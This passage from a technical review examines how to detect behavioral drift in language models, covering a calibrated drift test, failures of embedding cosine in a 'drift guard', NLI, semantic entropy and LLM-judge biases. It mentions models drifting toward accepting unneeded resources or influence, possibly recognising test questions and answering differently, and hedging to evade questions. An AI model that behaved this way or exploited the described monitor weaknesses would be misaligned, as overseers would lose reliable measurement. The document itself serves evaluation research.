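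Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* goes further by creating drift of a known strength. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. He then asked 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would decline resources or influence it didn't need. A separate language model labeled the answers. The table shows the change in the percentage of answers in which the model declined, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

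| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

Kaplan had every model answer all the questions twice to find out how large a difference could arise by chance. The two sets of answers differed by 0.6 percentage points on average, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. He also calculated the smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. This was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on and roughly 6.5 to 11 points for the other setups. The 4.7-point drop at 25% is therefore too small for the test to detect reliably.

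A model trained on 75% harmful advice looked unchanged with reasoning on, but had drifted by 30 points with reasoning off. The questions and labeling method were the same in both cases, so a drift measurement applies only to the settings used.

A preliminary run also showed that a single overall score can hide a large change in one kind of behavior. For the model trained only on harmful advice, the average score over seven kinds of behavior moved by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score on self-interest fell by about 18 points. Embedding distance is an even more general score because it also combines topic and style, so a change confined to one kind of behavior could easily go unnoticed.

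Labels introduce errors of their own. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out as long as they are the same before and after the change. That is true of a constant offset, but missed cases and false alarms also shrink the measured drift:

measured change = (share of true cases detected + share of other cases correctly cleared − 1) × real change

*DART* (2026) gives realistic error rates for a related task, in which a language model judged whether another model's explanations had become more harmful. Compared with the consensus of two people on 200 examples, the judge detected 80.4% of the true cases and correctly identified 84.7% of the others as not more harmful. With those error rates, a real change of 10 percentage points in the share of more harmful explanations would be measured as 6.5 points.

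The errors don't cancel if the judge changes, which can happen without notice when the judge is a commercial model. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes mixing in a set of answers that people have already labeled and having the judge rescore them at regular intervals. Those answers and labels never change, so any shift in their scores must come from the judge.

Fixed questions can miss drift in behavior they don't cover, and a model might recognize them as a test and answer differently. Two judges rated Kaplan's questions about 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test, but the most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others. Kaplan studied only drift he caused by fine-tuning models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. A provider's routine update to a much larger model may cause smaller changes, and detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions.

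## Can the score be corrected for shared words?

Asking fixed questions and labeling the answers takes more work than computing a cosine, so developers have reason to try correcting the score first. Corrections range from changing the distance formula, which takes almost no work, to retraining the encoder.

### Changing the distance formula

The triplet tests by Rizwan and colleagues used Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which ranks embeddings of length 1 in the same order as cosine. The reason is that its square works out to

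‖A − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 × (A · B)

If both vectors have length 1, the first two terms are each 1 and the dot product is the cosine, so

‖A − B‖² = 2 − 2 × cos(A, B)

The "withhold" and "administer" instructions that Frias tested had a cosine of 0.9608, so their embeddings are √(2 × 0.0392) = 0.28 apart. The drift guard's cut-off, a cosine of 0.60, becomes a distance of 0.89, and the guard would approve the same pairs. AUROC wouldn't change either, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

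Nikiema and colleagues nonetheless report that switching from cosine to Euclidean distance improved results by 24–66% on the same embeddings. They obtained those figures with CodeBERT, an encoder for computer programs. In the table, a higher score means more similar under both measures, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Pair of programs | Same behavior? | Cosine | Euclidean score | Fall |
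|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and a renamed or reformatted copy | yes | 0.998 | 0.688 | 31% |
| Same task in two programming languages | yes | 0.992 | 0.595 | 40% |
| Original and a copy with altered logic | no | 0.999 | 0.758 | 24% |
| Solutions to different problems | no | 0.966 | 0.331 | 66% |

The reported improvement is how far the score fell for programs that behave differently. But the scores of equivalent programs fell too, by 31% and 40%, and the four groups stayed in the same order, with the altered-logic copies still scoring highest. The gain came from spreading out cosines that were all close to 1. Raising each cosine to the tenth power would lower 0.966 to 0.71, a 27% improvement by the same standard, without changing any ranking.

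Euclidean distance can rank pairs differently from cosine if the vectors vary in length, and Nikiema and colleagues suggest that cosine discards useful information about length. However, the dot product also depends on length, and its averages for CodeBERT were identical to the cosine's, which suggests that the vectors already had length 1. For text encoders, Euclidean distance did no better than cosine even by the paper's standard. MPNet's average score for antonyms was 0.77 with cosine and 0.79 with Euclidean distance. A form of Jaccard similarity computed on the embeddings lowered that average to 0.63, but the comparison has no synonym pairs, so the scores of texts with matching meanings may have fallen just as much.

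Frias found a more elaborate version of the same mistake in a system that mapped its length-1 embeddings into hyperbolic space, which is curved, and ranked texts by their distance there. Every vector of length 1 ends up at the same radius in that space, so the new distance always increases with the old one. The two distances gave identical rankings in a check on 400 vectors. Hyperbolic geometry can be useful when a model learns its embeddings in that space, but applying it afterward to length-1 vectors doesn't change the rankings.

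### Changing the encoder or adjusting for overlap

Unlike a new formula, a new encoder can change the rankings. The encoder mxbai was one of the two best at telling reversals from paraphrases with equal overlap, so switching to it is an obvious repair. Another is to measure the overlap and adjust for it. Frias tested both, and committed to his predictions and pass marks before running anything. The adjustment was a logistic regression, which has the form

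probability of the same decision = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ × cosine + b₂ × Jaccard overlap))

He fitted every parameter on his two-by-two corpus, then applied both repairs unchanged to the two collections from his audit of the drift guard. The table appears to show balanced accuracy.

| Repair | First collection | Second collection, written separately |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to mxbai and keep a single cut-off | 0.485 | 0.433 |
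| Logistic regression on cosine and overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |

Frias correctly predicted that the new encoder would fail for the same reason as a stricter cut-off. He also expected the regression to reach 0.70 on the second collection, but it scored close to chance.

The balanced accuracy of 0.750 is less impressive than it looks because the first collection has only 5 faithful rewrites. The model accepted all 5 and caught 13 of the 26 harmful edits, but misjudging a single rewrite would have lowered the score to 0.65. The second collection has only 10 faithful rewrites, so its result is also imprecise and doesn't rule out a small real benefit.

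The imaginary encoder from earlier shows how an adjustment can work for one writer and fail for another. Suppose its wording term is always 9 times the Jaccard overlap. Then

10 × cosine − 9 × overlap

leaves only the stance term, which is 1 for agreement and −1 for opposition. Now suppose another writer changes mostly minor words, so that an overlap of 0.4 goes with a wording term of 6 instead of 3.6. A reply that opposes the prompt gets −1 + 6 − 3.6 = 1.4, which is higher than the score for agreement. The adjustment subtracted the amount of wording similarity that was typical of the first writer.

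The link between overlap and meaning can also differ between collections. In Frias's first collection, faithful rewrites had an average overlap of 0.33 with their originals, compared with about 0.65 for harmful edits. A model that discounts a high cosine when overlap is high would do well there, partly because high overlap was a sign of a harmful edit. In the second collection, the overlap of faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, so some had more overlap than a typical harmful edit, and the same discount would lower their scores.

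A developer who tested only on the first collection would have thought the problem was largely solved. Even the best adjustment has limited benefit if the encoder captures little about the decision. On the two-by-two corpus, using the known answers to choose a separate cut-off for each overlap level raised balanced accuracy by only 0.05 to 0.15 over a single cut-off.

### Changing the text

A developer can remove distracting material from the text before encoding it, instead of adjusting the score. Li and colleagues suggest several ways to do this but don't test any.

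One correction is to replace names with placeholders, so that two texts don't look similar just because they mention the same company. This is risky when the stance depends on the names. Replacing each name with PERSON turns both "Hire Smith, not Jones" and "Hire Jones, not Smith" into "Hire PERSON, not PERSON", so their cosine similarity is exactly 1.

A language model can also extract only the passages that matter for the construct. For agreement, it might drop the restated question and keep the sentence that takes a position. But a language model that can reliably find that sentence could probably label its stance as well. Rewriting every text to a standard length and tone would reduce differences in style, though in a study of drift it could also erase a real change in tone.

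Their most developed proposal is counterfactual neutralization. A language model rewrites the text to remove the construct while keeping the topic, and the score of this neutral version is subtracted from the score of the original:

corrected score = f(original text) − f(neutral rewrite)

To measure agreement, f could be the cosine with the user's prompt. "Remote work makes teams less productive" might be rewritten as "Remote work affects how productive teams are". If the rewrite keeps the wording part z and removes the stance part c, its embedding in the imaginary encoder has length 3 instead of √10. Its cosine with the prompt is then the wording term divided by 3 × √10.

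| Reply | Cosine of reply | Cosine of neutral rewrite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees, identical wording | 1.0 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| opposes, identical wording | 0.8 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| agrees, partly shared wording | 0.4 | 0.32 | +0.08 |
| opposes, partly shared wording | 0.2 | 0.32 | −0.12 |
| agrees, unrelated wording | 0.1 | 0 | +0.10 |
| opposes, unrelated wording | −0.1 | 0 | −0.10 |

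The difference is positive for every agreeing reply and negative for every opposing one, so a single cut-off of 0 works for all six, whereas no single cut-off worked for the raw cosine.

The result depends on the rewrite changing only the stance. Suppose the neutral version of the second reply also loses a few of the prompt's words, so its wording term falls from 9 to 7. Its cosine drops to 0.74, the difference becomes +0.06, and the contradiction counts as agreement. The remote-work rewrite above has this problem, because it replaces "makes" and "less" and adds "affects how". Anyone who tries the method should check how much of the original wording the rewrites keep.

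Words can also be part of the construct being measured. In a worked example that doesn't use neutralization, Li and colleagues scored Reddit comments for gratitude. They treated features based on the comments' vocabulary as topic, and these features explained 78% of the variation in the score. But the highest-scoring comments were "Thanks!!", "Thank you!" and "Thanks", so some of that vocabulary probably expresses gratitude itself. Removing everything the words could predict would remove much of what the score was supposed to measure.

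### Removing a direction from the embedding

Another approach leaves the text alone and edits the vector. In the simplest case, if a direction u of length 1 encodes the confound, the corrected embedding is

x − (x · u) × u

This leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, but the direction is hard to find. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) used labels and a method called LEACE, which makes the smallest average change to the embeddings that removes all correlation between them and the label. Afterward, no linear classifier can predict the label better than by always guessing the most common one.

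They tested erasure on ten encoders, removing information about either a document's source or its language from the embeddings. The largest gains came on summaries of Swiss court cases. In one test, which pooled German and Italian summaries, erasure raised how often the nearest text to a summary was the same case in the other language from 17.5% to 82.6% for the encoder E5-large. A similar test with Wikipedia and LexisNexis summaries of US Supreme Court cases showed a smaller gain for MPNet, from 26% to 34%. Clusters of policy texts from different sources also matched their true topics better after erasure.

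Erasure didn't seem to damage the embeddings in general, since two encoders did about as well as before on unrelated retrieval and similarity benchmarks. It helped most when a single direction accounted for much of the variation between texts, as language did in the Swiss data. It didn't help with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which had only a few articles each. Fan and colleagues also mention an earlier study of multilingual search in which removing language information gave mixed results.

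Word overlap is a property of a pair of documents, unlike source and language, which are properties of a single document. A reply about remote work and a reply about closing Main Street can both echo their prompts, but they repeat different words, so there's no obvious direction that represents "repeats the prompt". The results are therefore weak evidence about whether erasure could correct for shared words. Erasure seems more promising for confounds that a developer can label one response at a time, such as the language of a reply or whether it uses bulleted lists.

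Erasing the source can also remove part of the construct if the two are correlated. Suppose a researcher compares senators' posts with summaries of bills, and nearly all the posts oppose the bills. Erasing the source would then remove much of the opposition. Drift is an extreme case. If a developer labeled responses by model version and erased that label, the average embeddings of the two versions would become identical, which would remove the average change the developer wanted to measure.

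### Re-weighting the embedding

Some numbers in an embedding may change more than others when a sentence is negated. Cao uses this to build a small adapter that changes the weight of each number without changing the encoder. The method starts from sets of three texts: a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation.

1. For each position in the embedding, calculate how much it adds to the cosine between the sentence and the paraphrase.
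2. Subtract what it adds to the cosine between the sentence and the negation.
3. Average this difference over all the sets, and divide by the largest average of any position. Call the result v.
4. Multiply that position in every embedding by a weight proportional to e^(a × v), where the constant a controls how strongly the adapter favors negation.

For example, if a is 2, a position with v = 1 gets about 20 times the weight of a position with v = −0.5.

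Cao first trained the adapter on human-rated sentence pairs and their negations. The adapter raised the share of test cases in which eight newer encoders scored the paraphrase above the negation from 77.3% to 81.9%. The correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point on a 100-point scale. A developer can avoid that loss on other tasks by using the original embeddings for them.

The same weights transferred poorly to SemAntoNeg, where the right answer combines a negation with an antonym. They raised average accuracy by only 2.4 points, to 61.0%. When Cao trained new weights on 1,000 SemAntoNeg examples, accuracy rose by 16 points to 75.2%, and 200 examples were enough for a gain of 14.5 points. So these embeddings contain useful information about negation that the ordinary cosine underuses. But the best weights depend on the kind of edit, so, as with Frias's regression, a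 good result on one kind of text may not carry over to another.

The adapter helps little if the encoder itself captures little about negation. MPNet reached only 45.7% on SemAntoNeg after training on 1,000 examples.

### Retraining the encoder

Retraining can change what the encoder represents as well as how the score weights it. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences. For a sentence about a plane flying in the clouds, one hedged version included "reportedly" and one negated version included "not flying". Contrastive training then moved each sentence's embedding closer to those of its hedged versions and farther from those of its negated ones. Both kinds kept most of the original wording, so the encoder could not use word overlap to tell them apart.

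The table shows MPNet's scores before and after this training, on a 100-point scale. The first four benchmarks test negation.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR (contrasting queries) | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR (queries that exclude something) | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Cannot (similarity of negated sentences) | 34.9 | 55.7 |
| Altered biomedical statements | 16.2 | 47.3 |
| General classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
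| General similarity ratings | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| General clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| General retrieval | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| Average of 56 general datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

After the retraining, MPNet did better than guessing on NevIR. It also scored the emphatic agreement about global warming above the flat denial, with cosines of 0.85 and 0.39. The denial had previously scored higher.

Truong and colleagues describe the general performance as competitive, and the average fell by less than two points. But retrieval and clustering each fell by about seven points, which gains elsewhere partly offset. The negation examples seem to cause most of the loss in retrieval. On a smaller set of benchmarks, training on negation alone cut the retrieval score from 48.5 to 30.9, while training on hedging alone left it almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on stance also made encoders more likely to return arguments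 about the wrong claim. A developer who needs both search and a behavioral measure may be better off with a separate encoder for each.

Training on negation can also teach an encoder to respond to the word "not" regardless of what it negates. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) explains how this can happen in encoders that match images with text. Every training example of the form "X without Y" contains "without", but if there are 1,000 concepts, each one appears as Y in only about one in 1,000 examples. The encoder therefore learns a general shift for "without" much faster than it learns to reject each Y. In one such model, the embeddings of "not" plus a concept collapsed onto a single point, whatever the concept. Truong and colleagues used more varied negations, including antonyms, which should reduce this risk. Their encoder's gain on NevIR suggests that it learned more than a general shift.

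Hedges are a bigger concern for measuring behavior. The training treats a hedged sentence as a good match for the original, which makes sense when the alternative is a flat denial. But a model that starts to hedge where it used to commit has changed its behavior, and it may also be evading the question. The hedging cues in the training data include "should", and weakening "must" to "should" was one of the edits the drift guard handled worst. Frias mentions that a better guard could build on this training data. That might help with negation but make sentences with "must" and "should" score as even more similar, so a developer would need to test those edits separately.

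## Do entailment models and LLM judges measure these behaviors better?

A corrected cosine is still a single number, so it can't show how two texts differ. Natural language inference (NLI) models and LLM judges process both texts together and can output a relation between them, such as "contradicts" or "agrees". The evidence mostly favors them over embeddings, but they also make errors, and shared words cause some of these too.

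### From a distance to a relation

An NLI model outputs separate probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutrality, whereas cosine similarity puts every pair of sentences on a single scale. For example, if the first sentence is "Remote work makes teams more productive", then "Remote work makes teams less productive" contradicts it and "Offices use a lot of paper" is neutral.

*Robusto-2* (2026), which compares people's and models' answers about driving scenes, replaces cosine with an LLM judge because it assumes that opposite answers to one question score as low as answers to different questions. Frias's reversals show that opposites can also score high and so look like agreement. The judge avoids both problems by first deciding whether two answers are comparable, then whether they agree.

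*RFCLLM* (2026) found both kinds of error when grading answers about network protocols. Cosine similarity with a cut-off of 0.6 accepted "Disconnected" as a match for "Connected" but rejected a correct answer that was longer than the reference. An LLM judge graded both correctly.

Entailment also has a direction, which cosine lacks. "The nurse must record the dose" entails "The nurse should record the dose", but not the reverse. If a model weakened the first instruction to the second, checking only whether the original entails the new version would miss the change. Two-way entailment, which requires each text to entail the other, would detect it.

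If one text contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, but *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that an NLI model's scores can change when the texts swap places. NLI probabilities need cut-offs too, and that study set them using 145 examples that an LLM had labeled and a person had corrected.

The neutral label is a bigger problem for measuring behavior. The answer "Yes, people on foot would be safer" agrees with closing Main Street to cars, but it doesn't strictly entail that the city should close the street. A model might label it neutral, and might give an evasive answer the same label. Long answers make a neutral label more likely. In the Reddit study by Krishnappa and colleagues, only 3.4–9.0% of the models' answers entailed the reference.

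### Two-way entailment and semantic entropy

The best-established use of two-way entailment is to find out whether a model keeps giving the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily when the model answers again. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) still treats semantic entropy as the foundational method of its kind. It has three steps:

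1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Compare each answer with one member of each existing group. If the two entail each other, given the question, add the answer to that group. If it matches no group, start a new one.
3. Add up the probability of the answers in each group c, and compute the entropy over the groups:

entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

When the model's token probabilities are unavailable, P(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris", "It's Paris" and eight other wordings of the same answer. Treating every wording as different gives an entropy of ln 10 = 2.30, but the semantic entropy is 0 because all ten answers mean the same thing. If seven answers mean Paris and three mean Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.61.

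The comparison has to include the question. "Paris" alone isn't a statement and entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well the entropy predicted wrong answers across 30 combinations of models and tasks. The average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. In one failure, two answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and one gave only 1998. The exact date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the exact date, so the method put the two versions in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain.

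Semantic entropy could help with drift because it measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning and ignores rewording, but it can't measure drift by itself. If an update changes ten answers from seven Paris and three Lyon to three Paris and seven Lyon, the entropy stays at 0.61. To detect the change, a developer would have to group the old and new answers together by meaning and compare each group's share before and after the update. A model that always agrees with the user, or always gives the same false answer, has an entropy of 0.

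Small samples also miss rare answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual estimate from ten answers was too low on average, compared with one from 100.

### How well do models group answers by meaning?

McCabe and colleagues also checked the grouping step. GPT-4o-mini answered 131 questions 100 times each, and a person grouped the answers by meaning. The table shows how often each method agreed with the person about whether two answers belonged together. It includes only questions whose answers had more than one meaning.

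| Method | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, NLI model | 85% |
| Two-way entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 84% |
| Embeddings, clustering radius 0.05 | 82% |
| Embeddings, clustering radius 0.10 | 79% |
| Embeddings, clustering radius 0.15 | 66% |

Embeddings with the best radius were nearly as good as entailment. Short answers to one question hardly vary in topic or format, which probably makes the task easier for an encoder. But a developer would need labeled answers to know that 0.05 was a good radius and 0.15 a bad one.

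Results from 2026 are mixed, and several are worse for small NLI models:

- *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact matching of short answers with two-way entailment on two question sets. AUROC fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method based on agreement between answers. In an audit of 200 pairs that the NLI model had merged, 8% were clearly wrong.
- *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) applied semantic entropy to the commands a model sends to other software. AUROC was 0.60 with entailment and 0.75 with exact matching, in a test of one model. Two commands are equivalent if they call the same functions with equivalent inputs, which NLI training doesn't cover.
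- *BEACON* (2026) used a newer NLI model, DeBERTa-v3, to detect hallucinations. Semantic entropy was the strongest of its signals, but reached an AUROC of only 0.595 alone.

LLMs seem to do better at the same task. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's entailment labels for pairs of agent actions matched those of four other LLMs 95–98% of the time, but DeBERTa-v3's only 41.6% of the time. The LLMs could agree because they share a bias rather than because their labels are right, especially since three of the other four also come from OpenAI.

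*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which LLM judges grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy. The judges most often erred by separating long-winded refusals that meant the same thing, which would matter in a study of evasion. Accuracy also depends on the choice of LLM. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) compared 13 LLMs before choosing one as its NLI judge, using only pairs on which at least 80% of human annotators had agreed. This is a sensible way to reject bad judges, but it doesn't test them on ambiguous pairs.

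### Replacing the drift guard

Frias tried an NLI cross-encoder in place of cosine in the drift guard that had missed all 56 harmful edits.

| Measure | AUROC, first collection | AUROC, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.285 | 0.267 |
| NLI cross-encoder | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The NLI model did much better than cosine on both collections, at least in that it did not rank the edits backwards, but on the second it was close to chance (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.71). The regression on cosine and overlap showed a similar drop from the first collection to the second.

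Both collections are small, so neither result is precise. Frias doesn't identify the cause of the drop. It may be the tendency of entailment models, documented with HANS, to predict "entailment" when two texts share most of their words. For future work, he suggests using an LLM judge to compare pairs, but only for the kinds of edit it has been shown to catch. He has not demonstrated such a judge.

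### Detecting unsupported answers

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (December 2025) tested on the same data whether embeddings, NLI and an LLM judge could detect hallucinated answers, meaning answers that a source document doesn't support. The main test used ChatGPT answers from the HaluEval benchmark.

Coverage is the share of hallucinated answers that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of faithful answers that it flags. Making a detector stricter raises both, and a detector that flags everything reaches 100% on both. A false positive rate therefore means little without the coverage, and a fair comparison between detectors holds coverage equal.

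Sinha set the cut-offs with conformal prediction, which puts the cut-off where about 95% of several hundred known hallucinations score above it. If new hallucinations resemble the known ones, about 95% of them will score above it too.

| Method | Coverage | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BGE embeddings | 94.3% | 100% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% |
| One NLI model | 94.2% | 100% |
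| Cross-encoder trained for search | 94.9% | 99% |
| Attention patterns inside a model | 98.6% | 100% |
| Two NLI models combined | 93.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 67.0% | 7% |

The judge's false positive rate of 7% was far lower than the rest, but the judge missed a third of the hallucinations. Sinha therefore estimated the embeddings' false positive rate at a cut-off where they also caught 67% of hallucinations. It was still about 78%, higher than the 67% expected from flagging answers at random, so the judge's lower coverage doesn't explain its advantage over embeddings.

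The judge's advantage over NLI is less certain, because Sinha gives no result for the NLI ensemble at the judge's 67% coverage. Ignoring a random 28% of the ensemble's flags would cut its coverage from 93.2% to 67% and its false positive rate from 57% to 41%. A well-chosen cut-off would probably do better, so the judge's lead at equal coverage would be at most about 34 percentage points, not 50. The two can't be compared at 93% coverage, because the judge gave only a one-word label and so had no cut-off to adjust.

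Sinha's results suggest that this LLM judge was better at the task than similarity, but they are weaker evidence for Sinha's conclusion that reasoning succeeds where similarity fails. The judge could answer only "faithful" or "hallucination" and was limited to ten tokens of output, so it couldn't write out any reasoning.

The study's results also depended heavily on the choice of test. When Sinha made false answers by swapping in answers to other questions, a combined score based on embeddings, NLI and token matching had 95.8% coverage with no false positives. On HaluEval, the same score flagged every faithful answer. On two other collections of model-written text, its false positive rates were 88% and 50%.

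None of this directly tests agreement or evasion. An answer can be fully supported by a document and still avoid the question, and it can agree with a user about something the document doesn't mention.

### Do the scores match experts' judgments of similarity?

*IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) compared automated scores with experts' views of which texts express similar ideas. The texts were comments by teachers and language models on students' mathematical reasoning and essays. In each task, an expert saw three comments on the same work and picked the one whose content differed most from the others. The experts completed 640 tasks for mathematics and 458 for essays.

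Nam and colleagues tested word overlap (BLEU), 16 embedding models, two kinds of topic model and two LLM judges. Topic models represent a text by the mix of topics its words suggest. The LLMs picked the odd one out directly, five times per set. For the other methods, the researchers converted the pairwise similarities into probabilities. For three texts A, B and C, their formula simplifies to

P(A is the odd one out) = sim(B, C) / (sim(A, B) + sim(A, C) + sim(B, C))

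The table shows the average Hellinger distance between each method's probabilities and the experts' choices, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

| Method | Mathematics | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| BLEU | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings (OpenAI's ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Topic model (LDA) | 0.639 | 0.476 |
| Topic model (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 |
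| GPT-4.1 judge | 0.541 | 0.374 |

The judge matched the experts best on both tasks, and embeddings did barely better than equal probabilities. However, the conversion formula puts embeddings at a disadvantage. Suppose the experts pick A and an encoder also picks A, with a cosine of 0.9 between B and C and 0.8 for the other two pairs. The formula gives A a probability of only 0.9/2.5 = 0.36. The Hellinger distance is then √(1 − √0.36) = 0.63, hardly better than the 0.65 for equal probabilities. A judge that always put all its probability on one answer would average a better 0.60 even if it was right only 40% of the time.

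The distances therefore don't show how often the embeddings ranked the texts correctly. A second experiment is more direct evidence of a problem. Nam and colleagues rewrote two comments in a more formal style without changing their content. Similarity scores rose by 17% to 82% for the five embedding models they list, but changed by 5% or less for the two judges. The exact percentages mean little because the experiment used only two comments, which were chosen because their similarity scores were low.

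As a judge, GPT-4.1 matched the experts' majority choice on 71% of the easy mathematics tasks and 44% of the hard ones, where guessing would get 33%. Asking an LLM for a direct similarity score worked less well than asking it to pick the odd one out. Nam and colleagues recommend using LLM judges to decide which texts people should review, not to replace the reviewers.

### Position, length and the choice of judge

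LLM judges can respond to irrelevant features of the texts. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), four small open models judged which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. Swapping the order of the passages reversed the choice in 24–45% of pairs. In about three quarters of those cases, the model gave its choice a probability above 0.95 in both orders, so high confidence was not evidence that the judgment was reliable.

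Larger models can have this problem too. *EvasionBench* used three LLMs to choose between conflicting labels from Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In a test on 5,541 examples, Opus's label won 63.5% of the time when it always came first and 68.6% when the order was random. Running each comparison in both orders reveals the inconsistency but doubles the number of model calls.

The order in which two texts are presented may be especially likely to affect an LLM judge's choice when the texts are nearly alike. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine models with up to about 12 billion parameters choose between human and machine summaries of similar length. The more words the two summaries shared, the more often the choice depended on their order. This is partly reasonable, since similar summaries may be equally good, but two texts can also be nearly identical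 when a single word reverses the meaning.

As the summaries shared fewer words, most of the judges increasingly preferred the machine's. Fang and colleagues call this a bias, but the machine summaries may sometimes have been better.

Length also affects the judges' ratings. When Yu and colleagues shortened passages while trying to keep their meaning, the judges rated them as less relevant. Lengthening raised the ratings of passages initially rated low. Another LLM checked that the meaning was the same, but it may have missed relevant details lost in some of the shortened passages.

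Different judges can also label the same answers very differently. On the 3,645 answers in *EvasionBench* that the first two models had labeled differently, Opus chose "direct" for 53%, GPT-5.2 chose "intermediate" for 57%, and Gemini chose "fully evasive" more often than either. These were the hard cases, about 16% of the total, so the judges would differ less over all the answers.

Small changes to the rubric can have a similar effect. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that reordering the rubric or relabeling the scores shifted judges' scores somewhat, and that attaching a score to a reference answer in the prompt shifted them substantially.

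### Self-preference

A judge may also favor its own output. To separate this favoritism from ordinary mistakes, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge picks its own inferior answer with how often it picks an equally inferior answer from another model. If the rates are 40% and 35%, self-preference accounts for 5 percentage points, and the other 35 reflect how hard the question is to judge.

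*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that some studies also find that judges prefer responses from models in their own family. This is a greater concern when a judge chooses the better of two responses than when it labels whether a response agrees with the user. But *EvasionBench* had Opus and Gemini judge disputes between their own labels, so self-preference could have affected which labels were chosen. A developer comparing two versions of a model can reduce the risk by using a judge from another family.

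### Do shared words mislead judges too?

Yu and colleagues tested this by adding one sentence to the start of passages that both people and the judges had rated irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", there were three versions:

- One answered the query without using its words, by explaining that "these orange cyprinids" keep increasing in size.
- One used the words in an irrelevant sentence about grouping words in text data.
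- One just repeated the query.

The models usually rated the answer in different words 1 or 2 out of 3. Adding the irrelevant sentence also raised the ratings, though Qwen still mostly gave 0. Repeating the query had the largest effect. Gemma gave most of these passages the top rating even though the added sentence contained no answer, while Mistral and Qwen were less affected.

This is worrying for studies of evasion, since a reply can restate the question and then avoid it. But the four models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters and used a rubric for relevance, not evasion. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) found that judges' false positives on ordinary documents were not strongly associated with the presence of query words. However, it examined only irrelevant documents that ranked in the top 100 for a query, and if most of those contained the query words, an association would have been hard to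 detect. The two results could both hold if shared words usually don't mislead judges, but a text that repeats the whole question does.

### Cost, reproducibility and validity

| Method | Cost | Reproducibility | Evidence of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match of a stated verdict | almost none | exact | good when answers have a fixed form |
| Embedding cosine | one run per text | high if the developer keeps the same model file | weak for agreement, evasion and drift |
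| NLI model | one run per pair and direction | high if the developer keeps the same model file | good for grouping some short answers, but varies between collections |
| LLM judge | one prompt per pair, or more to check for position bias | lower for hosted models, which can change or disappear | strongest, but specific to the rubric, judge and task |

*HEDGE* (2025) compares clustering methods and shows that the difference in compute grows with the number of texts. Ten answers need 10 encoder runs, but up to 90 NLI runs if every pair is compared in both directions. One hundred answers need 100 encoder runs and up to 9,900 NLI runs. LLM judges can still be affordable when there are few pairs. Sinha paid about $0.02 for 200 judgments by GPT-4o-mini.

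Reproducibility can be a bigger problem than cost when using an LLM judge. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to decide entailment, but OpenAI had retired it by the time McCabe and colleagues ran their study, which used GPT-4o-mini instead. A judge with downloadable weights avoids this problem, as does a small classifier trained for one task, such as the evasion classifier that matched much larger models on *EvasionBench*.

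The evidence for LLM judges is strongest for behaviors where researchers have compared the judges' labels with people's, as several sycophancy studies have done. The hallucination results and *IDEAlign* make it more plausible that a judge would work for another behavior, but each behavior still needs its own comparison with human labels.

Sinha suggests saving money by using embeddings as a first filter and sending only the flagged cases to an LLM. When measuring drift, this filter could discard the most important cases. If it passed over every pair with a cosine above 0.60, the instruction that changed from "withhold" to "administer" would never reach the LLM.

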